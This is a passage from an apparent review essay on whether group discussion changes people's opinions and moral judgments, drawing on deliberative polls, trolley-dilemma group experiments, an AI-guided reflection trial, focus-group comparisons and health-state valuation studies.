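| Two meetings and an online forum | 6 hours | Online replies | 11.6 | 0.11* | 0.10 |
| Citizens' panel | 20 hours | Seven, in person | 17.2* | 0.27* | 0.23* |

These effects are small. The largest is about a quarter of a point, and it took twenty hours to produce. The paper also reports pooled effects of 0.55 and 0.64 on two attitudes, but these match the sum of the four methods' effects, not their average. Six of the 24 comparisons with reading (six attitudes for each of four methods) were significant, when chance alone would produce about one.

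The citizens' panel produced the most change, but its members also heard the most experts and worked through the most case studies, so the extra change may come as much from information as from discussion. The brief session comes closest to a test of discussion alone, because it had no experts and lasted only two hours. It raised knowledge a little more than reading did, and it shifted one of the six attitudes, moving people by 0.19 towards ranking medical research above a doctor's knowledge of the patient.

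The case that every group discussed did not significantly change any of the average opinions. Carman and colleagues wrote it to present moral trade-offs, and participants had to choose between a large hospital with better results and a small local one. Some put survival rates first, while others cared more about respectful, personal treatment or worried about what losing business would do to the local hospital. Discussion may change opinions more easily when people lack facts than when their values conflict. But participants who learned from each other could also have moved in opposite directions, leaving the averages about the same. Participants thought the experience had affected their opinions, with average scores between 3.0 and 3.4 out of 4. This fits that possibility, though people may be poor judges of what changed their minds.

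Another weakness of the trial is that about 29 per cent of the people assigned to a discussion never turned up, compared with 9 per cent of those assigned to read. People who make time for a discussion may be more open to it, so the figures may somewhat overstate the effect discussion would have on everybody.

An earlier controlled trial suggests that discussion can also make people's views harder to change. In *Does deliberation make a difference?*, Abelson, Eyles and colleagues (2003) gave people varying opportunities to deliberate about a community's health goals and questioned them before and after. Opinions seemed more open to change with more deliberation, but the team also saw potential for them to become more entrenched. Someone who has heard objections to her view and found answers to them will give the same rating as before, but with more confidence, so a trial that records only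 ratings would show no effect on her.

### Ten minutes of discussion after seven minutes of thought

In all these trials, the people who didn't discuss an issue had little help in thinking about it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested structured reflection directly. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, recruited 1,465 people in the United States. Each participant considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid health cover, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public places.

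Participants read a short neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy on a scale from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities, chosen at random. Some watched an unrelated video. Others wrote down their view and the main reason for it, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might argue. The rest worked through the same questions with an AI chatbot, which Li and colleagues had instructed to stay neutral and to prompt people's own thinking rather than persuade them. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes with two others who had done the same activity, and gave a final rating. The results cover the 391 groups of three (1,173 people) in which all three members finished.

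Movement here means the average distance in points between two ratings, regardless of direction.

| Activity before discussion | Movement during the activity | Changed their rating | Changed between for, neutral and against | Movement over the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant video | 0.24 | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.79 |
| Written reflection | 0.30 | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.76 |
| Reflection with AI | 0.42 | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.73 |

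The people who watched the video serve as the baseline. One in six of them gave a different rating seven minutes after their first answer, with no new information about the policy. They may have kept thinking about the policy during the video, but much of the 0.24 is probably the ordinary inconsistency in people's answers that Boerstler and colleagues measured. Compared with the video, written reflection moved ratings only 0.06 more, and reflection with the AI moved them 0.18 more.

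The discussion then moved the video group by 0.70 and the AI group by 0.55. Answering a third time would have produced some movement by itself. If that was again 0.24, something else must have moved the video group by at least 0.46 on average, nearly eight times what seven minutes of writing added to the video's effect. People who had reflected with the AI moved more before the discussion and less during it. All three groups finished with about the same total movement (0.79, 0.76 and 0.73), and the differences could easily be due to chance.

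The stages add up to more than the totals because some people reversed part of their earlier movement. Someone who goes from 4 to 5 and then back to 4 has moved two points across the stages but none overall. The sum of the stages exceeds the total by 0.15 points for the video group (0.24 + 0.70 − 0.79) and 0.24 for the AI group (0.42 + 0.55 − 0.73). Each point reversed adds two points to this gap, so people reversed about 0.08 and 0.12 points respectively during the discussion, a little under a third of the earlier movement in both groups. Changes that people made while reflecting with the AI were apparently no more durable, in proportion, than those made while watching a video.

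Written reflection also left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. Landemore and Mercier would predict this, since people writing alone mostly find reasons for their own side. But the effect was small (0.14 standard deviations) and only just significant (p = 0.041). It was also one of 18 exploratory comparisons, about one of which would be expected to reach significance by chance. The difference was no longer significant after the discussion. This evidence is too weak to conclude that thinking alone makes people extreme.

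The evidence that discussion brought people closer together is stronger. Li and colleagues measured the gap between the two most distant opinions in each group of three. During the discussion it shrank by 0.37 points in the video groups, 0.45 in the written-reflection groups and 0.56 in the AI groups. Participants were anonymous and gave their ratings in a survey, so they had little reason to pretend to agree, although some may have stuck to a compromise they had just typed. Average opinion moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and against the Medicaid requirement but did not move on broadcasting, so the convergence was not a general drift towards the middle of the scale.

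Li and colleagues speculate that reflecting with the AI let people rehearse a discussion in their heads, so they got some of its benefits early and had less to gain from the real one. The similar totals are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that ten minutes of discussion with two other people brings everyone to roughly the same point whatever they did beforehand.

The trial can't show which explanation is right because all 391 groups went on to discuss the policy. Testing this would require a comparison group who reflect alone for seven minutes and then for another ten, rating the policy at the same three moments. If their ratings also moved by about 0.75 in total, time spent on the question would explain the result and discussion would hardly matter. If their ratings moved by only 0.30 or 0.40, most of the remaining movement would be due to discussion. The large movement once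 people started talking makes the second outcome more likely, but this is still a guess. Ten minutes of text chat between strangers is also very different from four days in a jury, so the trial might understate what discussion can do or capture only its quickest effects.

### Do the changes last?

Participants in New Haven and in the trial by Li and colleagues gave their final answers right after the discussions. To find out whether a change lasted, researchers have to question both the discussion group and the comparison group again later. Suppose that a month after the invented trial, the people who discussed have fallen from 5.9 to 5.6 and those who thought alone from 5.7 to 5.4. Both groups have lost 0.3, but the 0.2 that discussion added remains. If instead the people who discussed are still at 5.9 and those who thought alone have risen to 5.9 too, discussion only made the change happen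 sooner.

In New Haven, the follow-up lasted about a day. The participants who discussed tax sharing on Saturday morning did not drift back towards their earlier views after they went on to discuss the airport. By the end of the weekend they had moved a further 0.090 towards sharing, though the groups had returned to both issues on Sunday morning.

America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought together 523 registered American voters in 2019, had a longer follow-up. Levine reports in *the “America in One Room” experiment* that the most polarizing proposals generally lost support over the weekend. Republicans typically became less supportive of proposals further to the right, and Democrats of proposals further to the left. About a year later, the organisers questioned the participants again, along with a control group that had stayed at home. The two groups still differed in their voting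 intentions and their votes. The organisers attribute this to a lasting rise in political engagement.

The weekend's effect on voting was still measurable a year later, which is a long time for such a short event. But people can vote differently because they follow politics more closely, without ranking their values differently, so the votes are only indirect evidence about values. The control group missed the briefing and the experts as well as the small groups, so the difference can be attributed only to the weekend as a whole, not to discussion alone.

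## Do groups reach different moral judgments from people deciding alone?

Most of the trials of discussion were about policies, and people who learn new facts about a policy can change their answers without changing their values. Psychologists who study moral judgment often use short invented cases that state the relevant facts. Gawronski, Ng and Dale, in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, describe the two standard versions of the sacrificial dilemma, in which harming one person would save several. In the switch dilemma, usually called the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, somebody can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path.

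Researchers call an answer utilitarian if it favours the act with the best overall outcome, and deontological if it follows a moral rule such as "do not kill". These labels don't describe the person's reasons for the answer. A person may refuse to push the man because she believes in the rule, fears prison, or doubts that his body would stop a trolley.

The psychologist Joshua Greene's influential theory traces deontological answers to quick emotional reactions against causing harm, and utilitarian answers to a slower weighing of consequences. If the theory is right and discussion makes people think harder, groups should give more utilitarian answers than people deciding alone. Experiments testing this have had mixed results.

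### Verdicts that the members did not keep

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, compared people's private ratings with the ratings they agreed on in groups. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes both experiments in full. In the first, 73 people in Munich read 16 scenarios in which somebody breaks a norm to benefit a larger number of people. In one, a journalist ignores evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because exposing it would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. Participants privately rated how acceptable each decision was, from 1 to 7. They then discussed eight of the scenarios in groups of four or five, for up to three minutes each, and agreed on a rating for each one. Finally, they rated all 16 alone again.

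The groups rated the norm-breaking as more acceptable than their members had when deciding alone. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.4 times as great for a group as for a person alone, whether the character acted or, like the journalist, did nothing. On average, people's private ratings after the discussions were the same as before, for both the discussed and the undiscussed scenarios. The data favoured no change in private ratings over some change by about 16 to 1. Keshmirian concludes that people consented to verdicts they did not necessarily accept themselves.

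The second experiment, with 70 people in 15 online groups, supports this less clearly. The average rating was 3.87 alone, 4.11 in the group and 4.01 alone again. The rise in the group was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but a second analysis gave a Bayes factor of about 2, which is weak evidence in either direction. More than half of the rise (0.14 of 0.24 points) remained in the final private ratings. These did not differ significantly from the first ratings or from the group's, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people went back to their old opinions.

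Keshmirian tested three explanations. If people wanted to look principled in front of others, groups should have been less utilitarian, and they were not. If discussion had given people better reasons, they should have kept their new ratings when alone again, but the effect faded. She favours a third explanation, that approving of a norm violation is less stressful in a group, so the effect fades once people are alone. In the second experiment, participants scored lower on an anxiety questionnaire after the group stage than after the first private stage.

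But participants' stress scores were even lower after the final private stage. If less stress makes people more utilitarian, their ratings at that stage should have been the most utilitarian. Keshmirian suggests that the calm carried over from the discussion, but then its effect on judgment should have carried over too. People may also have relaxed because they were reading the same scenarios for the third time. The team did not include the stress explanation in its preregistered plan.

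### Less utilitarian answers in Japan and China

Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found a shift in the opposite direction among 119 women students in Japan. The students first had five seconds to say whether they should pull the lever in the trolley dilemma. They then filled in a questionnaire about their reasons and answered again with no time limit. After about five minutes' discussion in groups of three or four, they answered a third time, individually and without having to agree. The number in favour of pulling the lever fell from 63 (52.9 per cent) to 52 (43.7 per cent) after solitary thought, and to 44 (37.0 per cent) after discussion.

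Support for pulling the lever therefore fell slightly more after the students thought alone than after the discussion, the reverse of what Greene's theory predicts. Because everyone went through the stages in the same order and nobody answered three times without a discussion, the final drop could be an effect of talking or the continuation of a decline that began when the students thought alone. The questionnaire may also have contributed, since it asked whether they agreed with statements such as that they did not want to be responsible for victimising one person.

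Hashimoto and colleagues think the students became less willing to take responsibility rather than more committed to the rule against killing. Agreement with the statements about responsibility rose from an average of 4.99 to 5.31, and students who agreed more strongly were less likely to favour pulling the lever. But agreement with statements about the dignity and rights of the one person also rose, from 4.25 to 4.47, and after the discussion, stronger agreement with these statements also predicted refusal, so some students may have come to give the rule more weight.

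In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision-Making*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 99 Chinese adults aged 18 to 26 and 84 adolescents aged 12 to 16 what they would do in both dilemmas. Participants decided alone, then in groups of three acquaintances who had to agree. The table gives the percentage who chose to pull the lever or push the man. The last column, which is not from the study, gives the percentage calculated for groups formed at random whose members kept their private opinions and let the majority decide.

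| Participants and dilemma | Alone | In the group | Expected from majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, trolley | 45.5% | 35.5% | 43% |
| Adults, footbridge | 24.2% | 3.0% | 15% |
| Adolescents, trolley | 77.4% | 84.6% | 87% |
| Adolescents, footbridge | 54.8% | 60.7% | 57% |

The adolescents did not change significantly. The adults became less willing to act, although the decrease in the trolley dilemma could be due to chance (p = 0.073). The decrease in the footbridge dilemma was highly significant, but the analysis counted every member of a unanimous group as a separate answer, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

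The last column shows that a group's verdict can differ from the average private opinion even if nobody changes their mind. If each person would act with probability p, the probability that a majority of three favours acting is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Majority rule therefore amplifies whichever opinion is more common, turning 77 per cent in favour of acting into about 87, and 24 per cent into about 15. On this calculation, majority rule comes close to the adolescents' verdicts and accounts for some of the adults' shift.

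Majority influence could even account for the whole difference between group and individual judgments, because the trios were made up of acquaintances and not assembled at random. Only one of the 33 adult groups decided to push the man, and two of its three members had already chosen to do so alone. The other 22 adults who would have pushed him were spread over 32 groups, so each of them could have been outnumbered two to one. Jiang and colleagues reject majority influence as an explanation, but their argument is about the majority in each age group, not in each trio.

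The groups' reasons also suggest that a verdict may not reflect people's values. Adult groups that chose not to act most often said that the five people were to blame for standing on the tracks. The next most common reason was legal trouble, and few groups mentioned a moral principle such as not harming others. Some disputed the facts and said that pushing the man wouldn't save anyone. People who decided to act didn't necessarily think it was right, either. Adults who chose alone to pull the lever rated the morality of their choice at an average of only 3.33 out of 7.

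### Three ways to arrive at the same answer

Even a consistent shift towards utilitarian answers would not show which value had changed. In the usual dilemmas, choosing the better outcome means breaking a rule and nearly always means acting instead of doing nothing. Someone who pulls the lever may care more about saving five people, care less about the rule against killing, or be more willing to act.

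Gawronski and colleagues use psychopathy to illustrate the problem. People who score high on psychopathy measures give more utilitarian answers to traditional dilemmas, though it seems unlikely that they care more about the greater good. A method that separates the possible causes shows that they are less sensitive to both consequences and norms, and less inclined to do nothing.

This method is the CNI model. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research using the model, defines its three quantities as sensitivity to consequences for the greater good (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction over action (I). Researchers estimate them from four kinds of dilemma, which differ in whether a norm forbids or requires an act and whether the act does more good or more harm.

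Denise's case could be rewritten this way in four versions. In two of them, the brother has spoken in confidence, so a norm forbids telling his sister. In the other two, the assistant has promised him that it will tell her if he starts drinking again, so a norm requires telling her. Within each pair, telling her does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other.

The model treats an answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, a person chooses whatever has the better consequences. If she does not, she follows the norm with probability N. If she follows neither, she prefers doing nothing with probability I and acting with probability 1 − I. She can therefore arrive at a forbidden but beneficial act by following the consequences, or by following neither consequences nor norm and then acting anyway:

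P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose that for people deciding alone, C is 0.20, N is 0.30 and I is 0.50. The probability that they choose the act is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.48. In groups, researchers find a probability of 0.58. C might have risen to 0.35, but the result would be the same if N had fallen to about 0.06, or I to about 0.33. The other kinds of dilemma are needed to tell these changes apart, as the calculated probabilities of acting show:

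| Dilemma | Alone | Higher C | Lower N | Lower I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, more good than harm | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Forbidden, more harm than good | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Required, more good than harm | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Required, more harm than good | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

A traditional dilemma measures only the first row, where the three changes look identical. In the second row, breaking a norm would do more harm than good, so people who care more about consequences become less willing to break it, while people who care less about norms become more willing. People who are simply readier to act do so more often in every row.

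*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* applied the model to this comparison and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but did not differ in sensitivity to norms or preference for inaction. This counts against Keshmirian's explanation, because if being in a group makes breaking a norm less distressing, groups should be less sensitive to norms. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), which ran a similar test on language models, also attributes the shift in human groups to greater sensitivity to consequences.

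A higher C still doesn't prove that people's values changed. C summarizes their answers, and it would rise if members came to care more about the total good or if one of them pointed out a consequence that the others had overlooked.

Groups might also become more permissive without becoming more utilitarian. In *Compromising on Moral Issues*, Germar reports two studies in which people judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again. They rated separately how acceptable and how morally required the utilitarian and deontological options were. The results went against the claim that groups are more utilitarian. Groups instead settled on what all their members could agree to, and rated both options as more acceptable and less morally required than the members had alone.

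This could explain the result in Munich, where participants rated only the acceptability of the utilitarian option, so a group that had become more tolerant of both options would have looked more utilitarian. However, if groups found more acts acceptable, they should have a lower I in the CNI model, and the study that applied the model found no such difference. The distinction matters for recording values, because a jury that calls both telling the sister and keeping the secret acceptable has not ranked safety above confidentiality.

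### How opinions can converge while the average stays the same

Germar also found that group judgments changed the private judgments people gave afterwards, contrary to Keshmirian's first experiment. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* (Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, 2025) also reports such a change. The study, in Israel, recorded the brain activity of all four members of each group during the discussions. Participants gave private ratings before and after agreeing on a joint one. Like the experiment by Sobeh and colleagues, the study used ten trolley-type dilemmas and an eight-point scale, so the two papers may describe the same discussions and should not count as independent evidence.

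After discussion, members' private ratings were closer together. The average variance within a group fell from 5.9 to 3.4, so the typical spread went from about 2.4 points to 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 8. The distance between private ratings and the group's agreed rating fell by about half. Random changes in people's answers can't easily explain this, because they don't usually bring the answers closer together.

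The evidence from the brain recordings is much weaker. Opinions converged slightly more when activity in one region of the left frontal lobe rose and fell together across members. The result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it appeared in only one of the two blood-oxygen signals the researchers measured.

Answers can converge like this while the average stays the same. Suppose four people rate the journalist's silence 1, 3, 5 and 7, and after talking rate it 3, 4, 4 and 5. The average is 4 both times, though all four have changed their answers. The overall average can also stay the same when groups move in opposite directions. If one group's average moves from 3 to 2 and another's from 5 to 6, the overall average is still 4, but each group has moved further in the direction it already leaned.

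Keshmirian's test of private ratings compared averages, so it could have missed changes like these. If people had simply kept their opinions, a group's average before the discussion should also have predicted its members' ratings afterwards, but she found no such correlation. Germar reports that group judgments moved towards the majority opinion within each group, which would leave the overall average unchanged if about as many groups leaned one way as the other.

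Convergence in private ratings is also weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems. Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory asked for the final rating right after the group agreed on one and gave participants 30 seconds to enter it. Some may have repeated the group's number because they had just heard it. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only immediate changes.

### Sharing money instead of sacrificing lives

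Dividing money is a more familiar problem than deciding whether to push someone off a bridge, and it allows compromise. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in China in which groups and individuals divided money in much the same way, perhaps because groups took the average of what their members wanted. Groups can't do that when the only options are to pull a lever or leave it alone.

Three ideas of fair sharing often come into conflict. Suppose a group has to choose how much three strangers will receive:

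| Option | Amounts | Total | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 50, 50, 50 | 150 | The smallest differences |
| Utilitarian | 20, 100, 180 | 300 | The largest total |
| Maximin | 60, 80, 110 | 250 | The most for the person who gets least |

A person who chooses the equal split may value equality itself, or may want to protect whoever is worst off and assume that an equal split does this. Ueshima (2019) proposes that egalitarian choices often follow a rule of thumb for protecting the worst-off. If so, someone who favours the maximin option should be able to persuade people who chose equality by pointing out that maximin gives the worst-off person 60 instead of 50.

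Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021), in *Social deliberation systematically shifts resource allocation decisions*, tested this with 322 people who made such choices on behalf of others. After their first decisions, some participants thought about similar choices alone while others discussed them in pairs, a comparison that most of the dilemma experiments lack. Discussion shifted people's choices by drawing attention to the person who would get least. Keshmirian cites the study as evidence that changes from deliberation last, unlike the shift in her own groups.

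A participant who switches from the equal split to the maximin option for this reason has changed her choice, and probably how she describes her values. But she may have cared about the worst-off person all along, in which case discussion helped her express a value she already had. Someone who values equality for its own sake could hear the same argument and keep her answer.

Other experiments on sharing have produced different shifts. In *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux had groups spend ten minutes discussing in writing how to distribute money, without having to reach a decision. Participants' preferences were more egalitarian afterwards. This need not contradict the results of Ueshima and colleagues, because in many choices the more equal option also gives more to the person who gets least. Only a choice where the more equal option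 gives that person less, like the one in the table, can show whether people care about equality or about how much the worst-off person gets.

In *Deliberation in group decisions*, by Jachimowicz and Puppe, groups played three rounds of a dictator game, in which the decision-maker decides how to divide a sum of money. The researchers varied whether members were like-minded and whether the group decided by its median vote or had to be unanimous. Deliberation made preferences more moderate, although they were expected to become more extreme.

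### Why the dilemma studies disagree

Separating group verdicts from private answers removes some of the disagreement between the studies. The utilitarian shift in Munich appeared in group verdicts, while the students in Japan answered privately after talking. But Jiang's team also measured group verdicts, and among adults these shifted in the opposite direction from those in Munich.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the results differed because of how the question was worded. Keshmirian's participants judged whether somebody else's decision was acceptable, whereas Jiang's said what they would do themselves. Hashimoto's students also had to imagine standing beside the lever. Agreeing to push a man to his death feels more like taking part than agreeing that the journalist's silence was acceptable. Across these three studies, answers became more utilitarian when people judged someone else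 and less utilitarian when they imagined acting themselves.

People also became less utilitarian in the two East Asian studies and more utilitarian in the German one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of wording from that of culture. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that where people cannot easily leave their relationships and form new ones, being disliked does them more harm, and acting invites more blame than doing nothing. A discussion would then remind people how others might judge them. Jiang's team cites a survey of 70,000 people in 42 countries, in which participants from Asia were more likely to reject the utilitarian choice. But the survey did not measure how people's judgments change in a group. The Chinese adolescents did not shift as the adults did, so nationality cannot be the whole explanation.

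Responsibility can affect answers in either direction. Sharing it may make a group more willing to approve of harming one person, but the Japanese students each had to decide alone whether they would kill the one worker, after hearing what others thought. A group can also avoid responsibility together, as the Chinese adults may have done when they blamed the five people on the tracks.

Participants in Germany, Japan and China all answered alone first, so their answers may have changed because they answered again rather than because they talked. This problem is more serious in some studies than in others. Repetition is an unlikely cause of the shift in Keshmirian's first experiment, because people's ratings returned to their starting point when they read the scenarios a third time. Random switching cannot explain the result for Chinese adults in the footbridge dilemma either, because it would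 tend to move a minority of 24 per cent towards a half, but the minority shrank to 3 per cent. In Japan, however, support fell at every stage, and the design cannot separate the effect of talking from that of answering again.

To find out which explanation is right, researchers could recruit people in Germany and Japan and randomly assign them to judge a stranger's decision or to say what they would do themselves. In each condition, some would agree on a group verdict, some would talk and then answer privately, and the rest would spend the same time thinking alone. Everyone would answer privately a week later. If wording is responsible, the direction of the shift should depend on the question in both countries. If culture is responsible, the direction should depend on the country, whichever question people answer.

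## What have health and environmental researchers found when they compared the two?

The dilemma experiments used invented cases, but health and environmental researchers usually question people because a public body has to decide which treatments to fund or which stretch of coast to protect. So they have had practical reasons to compare what people mention in interviews and in groups, how people rank patients before and after a discussion, and what people would pay for something that isn't sold.

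### What people mention

Guest, Namey and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing focus groups and individual interviews*, randomly assigned 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, to an individual interview or a focus group. Forty men were interviewed alone, and the other 310 formed 40 groups of about eight. The same woman conducted all the sessions and asked the same 13 questions about health and seeking care. These figures come from FHI 360's *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, an account by a colleague of the researchers.

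| | Interviews | Focus groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 40 | 40 |
| Men | 40 | 310 |
| Different health problems named | 31 | 32 |
| Problems per session | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Problems per man | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Sessions in which mental illness came up | 6 | 15 |

One question asked the men to name the most common health problems in their community. The two methods together produced 36 different problems, five of which came up only in groups and four only in interviews. Per session, the methods did equally well. Interviews did much better per man, but that comparison overstates their advantage, because the forty men interviewed had already named most of the 36 problems and interviewing another 270 would mostly have produced repeats. Still, interviews are the better choice for a researcher who wants a long list and can recruit only a few people.

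Kaplowitz and Hoehn (2001), in *Do focus groups and individual interviews reveal the same information*, found that people in focus groups described different uses of a natural resource and different ecosystem benefits than people in individual interviews did, and concluded that the methods are not substitutes. Researchers in this field often use these methods to prepare a survey that asks what people would pay for a resource. If nobody in the interviews mentions that a marsh shelters young fish, the questionnaire may leave it out, and respondents may not count it when they name a price.

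Guest and colleagues also looked for sensitive disclosures, meaning anything a man volunteered about his own experience that was highly personal, taboo, illegal or stigmatized. They found ten such themes, all of which came up more often in the focus groups than in the interviews. The difference was statistically significant for four of them, and two came up only in groups. FHI 360 notes that earlier studies had suggested the opposite. The interviewer was white, which may have made some men more guarded when they were alone with her.

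It would be a mistake to conclude that each man spoke more freely in a group. Six of the 40 men interviewed, or 15 per cent, brought up mental illness. If men in groups of eight had been just as likely to do so, each independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention per group would have been

1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73

That is about 29 of the 40 groups, nearly twice the 15 observed. The men may have held back in front of others, or had less chance to speak because eight of them shared the session. One man's story may also have encouraged others in his group to disclose, and a group in which five men spoke about mental illness still counts only once. The trial shows that a researcher is more likely to hear about a sensitive matter in a group session than in an interview, but not that any particular man is more likely to talk about it.

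*Comparing Focus Group and Individual Responses on Sensitive Topics* found a more mixed pattern among 55 people who make decisions about water in Phoenix, Arizona. On moderately sensitive topics, they gave similar answers in focus groups and in open-ended questionnaires they filled in themselves. On very sensitive topics, they volunteered less in the groups if they had no compelling reason to take the risk, but more if the discussion let them exchange important information. Professionals may need such a reason to speak up because they have reputations to protect among others in their field. The men in Durham may have had one too, if they thought others could learn from their experience of illness.

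A group can therefore widen the range of considerations and still suppress particular disclosures. Only one member needs to raise a consideration for it to be recorded, and one person's remark can remind others of something they would not have thought of alone. In an individual interview, as Brouwer, Powe and colleagues point out, information flows mainly from the respondent to the interviewer. But a disclosure depends on one particular person, who has to consider what these listeners will think of her and whom they might tell. In Denise's focus group, the man's story about the custody case alerted her to a danger she might not have thought of, but it also made it harder for her to say that she would tell the sister.

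### Which patients should come first

Dolan and colleagues' study of health care priorities had no comparison group, but its design is still useful. Participants answered the same questions privately near the start of the first meeting and at the end of the second, so they did not have to reach agreement. The moderators also aimed to give people time to consider their views rather than new information, so expert briefings cannot explain the changes in their answers.

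Before the discussions, about half of the 60 participants wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and people who use illegal drugs. Many no longer did afterwards. The questionnaire listed 21 characteristics that might raise or lower a patient's priority, and 105 answers moved from higher or lower priority to "the same", while 17 moved the other way. Ordinary inconsistency in people's answers would not normally produce such a lopsided result. Greater sympathy for smokers does not fully explain it either, because support for favouring the elderly also fell.

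Dolan and colleagues think that discussion made people reluctant to make clear-cut decisions because they came to see the choices as complicated. Participants also became less keen on giving the public more say, and more sympathetic to health care managers. If Dolan and colleagues are right, some people may have chosen "the same priority" because they believe that patients deserve equal treatment, and others because they no longer knew what to think. Asking participants how sure they were would have helped to distinguish the two groups.

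The questionnaire also asked about people who are largely responsible for their own illness. The number of participants who wanted to give them lower priority rose only from 17 to 21, although 18 participants changed their answers. As a group, then, participants became less willing to penalise smokers but no less willing to penalise people who bring illness on themselves. They may have kept the principle but come to doubt that it applies to smokers, perhaps after hearing how hard it is to quit. That would be a change in a factual belief. They may also have found it easier to endorse a principle in general than to apply it to someone in the room.

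The participants who changed their answers were spread across the ten groups, and so were the directions of change. If a persuasive member or a dominant opinion had caused the changes, people in the same group would have tended to move in the same direction. The pattern suggests a cause common to all the groups, such as the two weeks of private thought, the ranking exercises, or arguments that come up whenever people discuss these questions. However, this is a weak test because each group had only five to seven people.

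Some other studies have found changes that look more like greater concern for others. According to *Solidarity and cost management*, a Swiss study of priorities in health insurance, earlier research in the United States found that deliberation led citizens to give higher priority to the uninsured and made them more willing to abide by group decisions that differed from their own choices.

### What a state of health is worth

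Health economists assign numbers to states of health so that public bodies can compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve its quality. In the time trade-off method, a person imagines living for T years in poor health and says how many years in full health, T′, would be equally good. The value of that state of health is T′/T. If she thinks 50 years of constant pain would be as good as 35 healthy years, she values the state at 35/50 = 0.7, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Her answer depends on how much she cares about things like independence, dignity and a long life.

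Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2019), in *The effect of reflection and deliberation on health state values*, asked 57 people in the UK to value six states of health before and after a group meeting. At the meeting, participants first scored on their own how each state would affect their relationships, independence and four other aspects of life. They then discussed their scores but did not have to agree.

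On average, 75 per cent of participants changed the value they gave a state after the meeting, usually by 0.1 or more, but no state's average value changed by more than 0.06. For the state whose average changed most, 22 people raised their values and 25 lowered them.

The recordings suggest that persuasion caused few of these changes. Karimi and colleagues counted 33 disagreements. In 19, people agreed to disagree, in nine they ignored the disagreement, and five ended with somebody coming to agree. Participants said only 11 times that they had changed their minds, but they expressed uncertainty 47 times. Much of the change probably came from uncertain people answering a difficult question twice.

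In *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2006) found far fewer changes. Over five meetings, a panel of 15 gave 441 private valuations. After each round, the members learned the others' values, discussed the state of health and could revise their answers. They revised only 16 of the 441, or 3.6 per cent. Knowing the others' positions evidently put little pressure on them, though they never had to agree on a value. The members still found the discussions helpful, partly for reassurance about their first answers.

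Part of the gap between 75 and 3.6 per cent comes from how the researchers measured change. Karimi's participants had to answer again without seeing their earlier answers, so any small inconsistency counted as a change. Stein's panel could alter their existing answers, and people may leave an answer as it is even if they have begun to doubt it. The 75 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often people changed their minds, and the 3.6 per cent figure may understate it.

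Neither study had a comparison group that answered again without discussion. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2020) included one in an experiment with 163 business students, reported in *A comparison of individual and collective decision making*. Each student first worked alone to value three fairly mild states of health. Some then valued them again in pairs, agreeing on each answer, and a third time alone. The others did an unrelated task before valuing the states again alone.

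Values rose by about 0.03 with each repetition, whether or not students had worked in pairs. Deciding in pairs added an estimated 0.01, which was not statistically different from zero. It also had no detectable effect on the students' later private answers. However, Attema and colleagues acknowledge that students probably have similar views about length and quality of life, so they had little to persuade each other of.

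Prompting people to reflect alone has not had a clear effect on these values either. Stein and colleagues describe an Australian study of 92 people, some of whom received a booklet that explained what their answers implied and asked them to consider whether they still agreed. The booklet made no detectable difference.

Robinson and Bryan (2013) report a different result in *Does the Process of Deliberation Change Individuals' Health State Valuations?* After discussion, 74 per cent of their participants changed their valuations, and the overall values changed too. They used the person trade-off, which asks how many patients with one condition a health service would have to treat to do as much good as treating a given number with another. Karimi and colleagues point out that this method gives less consistent answers when repeated and brings in fairness between patients. Discussion may have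 more effect when people decide what to do for others than when they imagine their own illness. Dolan and colleagues' findings fit this explanation, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

### How a group can name a different price

Environmental economists often use a contingent valuation survey to put a price on something that nobody sells, such as a wilderness. Each respondent says how much she would pay to protect it, and the researchers add up the answers. In deliberative monetary valuation, people receive information and discuss it before naming a price. Some organisers then ask each person how much she would pay, while others ask the group for a price that would be fair for society.

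*Contingent Valuation*, a study of a wilderness area and a hydroelectric scheme, compared conventional interviews with a group method called the Market Stall and found that the group method performed better. It found that people in interviews had little motivation, received only standardised information and felt short of time, which kept them from considering their preferences carefully. These are good reasons to give people more time and help, but a longer interview could provide some of that too.

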